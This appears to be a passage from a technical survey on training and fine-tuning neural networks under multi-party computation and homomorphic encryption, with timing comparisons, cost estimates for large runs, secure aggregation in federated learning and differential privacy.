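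*GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) trained a tiny image classifier entirely on encrypted data. The classifier reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% in plaintext.

*Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a much larger model by splitting the work between a server and the data owner. The server multiplies encrypted data by the public weights, and the data owner decrypts each result, carries out the non-linear steps and encrypts the data again. This avoids bootstrapping, but the owner has to stay online. A step on 16 tokens took 58 minutes on a laptop GPU.

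Xie and colleagues' MPC fine-tuning was the fastest described here. They trained about 131,000 parameters in the last eight layers of RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model. A run of 150 steps on a training set of 32 sentences from film reviews took 2.5 hours and required 3.9 TB of communication per party.

They also found a weakness in faster methods, which reveal some intermediate results to the data owner. A data owner could use the results for one batch of 32 examples to build a copy of the provider's secret adapter (the trained addition) that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. Their system keeps these results hidden.

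The last column of the table is an estimate, based on the number of operations and the speed of the same type of GPU without encryption. It assumes a third of the GPU's rated 16-bit speed, except for the laptop, where Frery and colleagues' measurements imply 3.2 trillion operations per second. LoRA takes about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, because it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights.

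| Work | Model | Data timed | Parties and network | Time | Estimated slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohassel and Zhang | About 118,000 weights | 60,000 examples | 2, local network | 21,000 s | Too small to estimate |
| Mihara | About 6,800 weights | 4,800 images, 10 passes | 1 server | 2,967 s | Too small to estimate |
| Rho and colleagues | 2 layers, about 12 million weights; LoRA | 128 tokens | 1 server | 61 s | 550,000 |
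| Zhang and colleagues | 2 layers, about 14 million weights; LoRA | 2,048 tokens | 1 server | 651 s | 1.9 million |
| Frery and colleagues | 1 billion weights; LoRA | 16 tokens | Server and data owner, network time not included | 3,458 s | 170,000 |
| *SecP-Tuning*, full fine-tuning as a baseline | 355 million weights, all trained | Texts of 512 tokens | 2, at 3 Gb/s | 652 s | 4,400 to 70,000 |
| Xie and colleagues | Last 8 layers, about 100 million weights; LoRA | 544 tokens | 2 and a dealer, at 3 Gb/s | 60 s | 27,000 |

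Zhang and colleagues' slowdown is larger than Rho's only because they used an H200, which is about six times as fast as Rho's RTX 4090 at ordinary training.

The figures in *SecP-Tuning* are inconsistent. The lower slowdown applies if a step processed 16 texts, the batch size listed in the paper, and the higher one applies if it processed a single text. The times for the stages add up to 792 seconds, not 652. The paper also reports 971 GB of traffic per step, which would take more than 21 minutes on the stated network. The estimate by Xie and colleagues is therefore a safer basis for scaling up.

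### Estimating a large run

At about 6 operations per parameter and token, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Without encryption, the training run would take 73 days on 10,000 A100 GPUs, each performing 100 trillion operations per second. A 27,000-fold slowdown would extend it to about 5,400 years, and each of the two parties would need 10,000 GPUs. The most favourable reading of the *SecP-Tuning* figures still gives 880 years.

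This calculation assumes that the slowdown stays the same as the model grows, that the work divides perfectly among the GPUs, and that a dealer supplies the random material without delay. The first assumption is probably too pessimistic. Doubling a layer's width quadruples the matrix arithmetic per token but only doubles the number of values going through most non-linear functions. Since the non-linear functions cause most of the traffic, a wider model should slow down less than RoBERTa-large.

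A separate estimate of the traffic is therefore useful. Apart from the optimizer, Xie and colleagues' protocol needs 22.6 GB per party for 544 tokens and eight layers, or 5.2 MB per token and layer. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, each eight times as wide. If traffic grows in proportion to width, each party needs

5.2 MB × 8 × 80 ≈ 3.3 GB per token

For 15 trillion tokens, this comes to 50 billion terabytes. The transfer would take 1.6 years over 10,000 links between the two parties, each carrying a full 400 gigabits per second in both directions.

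The real figure would be higher. In a full training run the weights are secret too, so the matrix products also cause traffic. Longer texts also increase softmax traffic per token, and large models train on texts of thousands of tokens. When Xie and colleagues went from texts averaging 17 tokens to texts averaging 100, the number of tokens grew about sixfold but the softmax traffic grew almost tenfold.

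Better chips can speed up the computing at each end, but they can't remove this traffic, because the protocol requires it. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured the computing separately by running MPC software on one machine with no network. Inference was still 50 to 200 times slower than normal. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the network accounts for more than half of each 60-second step. Their 25.9 GB per step must count both directions, since sending it all one way would take 69 seconds. Sending half of it each way at the same time takes 35 seconds.

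With HE, the server needs no further messages once the owner has uploaded the encrypted data, so nearly all the time goes to computation, which better hardware can speed up. Mihara's program ran 49 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU. But even on a chip a thousand times as fast as an H200 at HE arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues' method would be about 1,900 times slower than ordinary training on an H200. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) extrapolates from Rho and colleagues' times and estimates that full fine-tuning of a model with 1.7 billion parameters would take 47 minutes per training example.

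### What is practical now

MPC is already fast enough to train small models on valuable data. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) describes training a model on blood-cell data with three computing parties. Hospitals can send their shares to these parties and then go offline. Twenty passes took about 1,200 seconds on a 5 Gb/s network and 2,700 seconds at 1 Gb/s. If transfer time is inversely proportional to network speed, about 825 seconds of each run did not depend on bandwidth, so a network faster than 5 Gb/s would save at most about 375 seconds.

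Fine-tuning a few parameters on a small dataset is possible too, as Xie and colleagues' 2.5-hour run shows. *PriFFT* (2025) limits the overhead by training only the final layers of models with up to 355 million parameters. A bank or hospital might accept such a delay for a few hundred confidential examples. The delay would be harder to justify for millions of documents, particularly if the institution could buy its own GPUs, secure them and train in plaintext.

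The most practical use is secure aggregation in federated learning. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends only its weight changes, called an update, to a central server. The server averages the updates and returns the new model. The raw data stays with each organisation, but *HE-OFT* (2026) notes that even one update can expose the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation lets the server compute the total of the updates without seeing any individual one.

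Suppose three hospitals want to change a model weight by 3, 5 and −2. Each splits its number into two shares and sends one to server A and the other to server B.

| | Update | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Hospital 2 | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| Hospital 3 | −2 | 4 | −6 |
| Total | 6 | 11 | −5 |

The servers publish only their totals, 11 and −5, which add up to 6, so the average change is 2. This adds little computation because the servers only do addition, and the hospitals do all the difficult computing in plaintext. The experiment that took 1,149 seconds when the servers masked the inputs took 20.5 seconds with a different way of generating the shares. *HE-OFT* uses encryption instead of shares. Each organisation trains its own adapter and contributes once, and the server adds up the ciphertexts.

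Secure aggregation suits organisations that already hold separate datasets and have enough computing power to train on them, but it does little for a developer with one large dataset on a rented cluster. It also doesn't fully protect participants from each other. If hospitals 1 and 2 share their updates with each other, they can subtract both from the total to get hospital 3's. A dishonest hospital can also submit a harmful update that nobody can inspect, so the protocol should at least limit the size of each update.

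### What the trained model can still reveal

MPC and HE protect the data during training, but they produce nearly the same model as ordinary training. That model can memorise personal details just as easily, and anyone who can use it may be able to extract them. Mihara states that encrypted training doesn't prevent this, and Xie and colleagues exclude attacks on the finished adapter from their security claims.

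Differential privacy addresses this problem by limiting how much any one record can affect the model. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set R of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ R) + δ

A small ε means strong protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1, an outcome that has a 1% chance without a patient's record has at most about a 2.7% chance with it. Someone who studies the model therefore can't learn much about whether the record was in the training data.

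Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training step. They compute a gradient for each example, shrink any gradient above a fixed size, and add random noise to the total. The noise lowers accuracy, especially with small datasets, which are the ones that multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption can handle.

Differential privacy doesn't hide the data from whoever runs the training, so it can't replace encryption, but the two can be combined. Mohassel and Zhang point out that the servers can add the noise directly to the secret shares. The model then satisfies differential privacy, and neither server sees the data.

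The guarantee covers one record at a time and weakens quickly when records repeat the same information. For ten such records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 at ε = 1 and offers practically no protection. A company secret that appears in hundreds of internal documents can therefore still end up in the model. The developer has to remove the duplicates before training or treat all the documents from one source as a single record, which requires much more noise.
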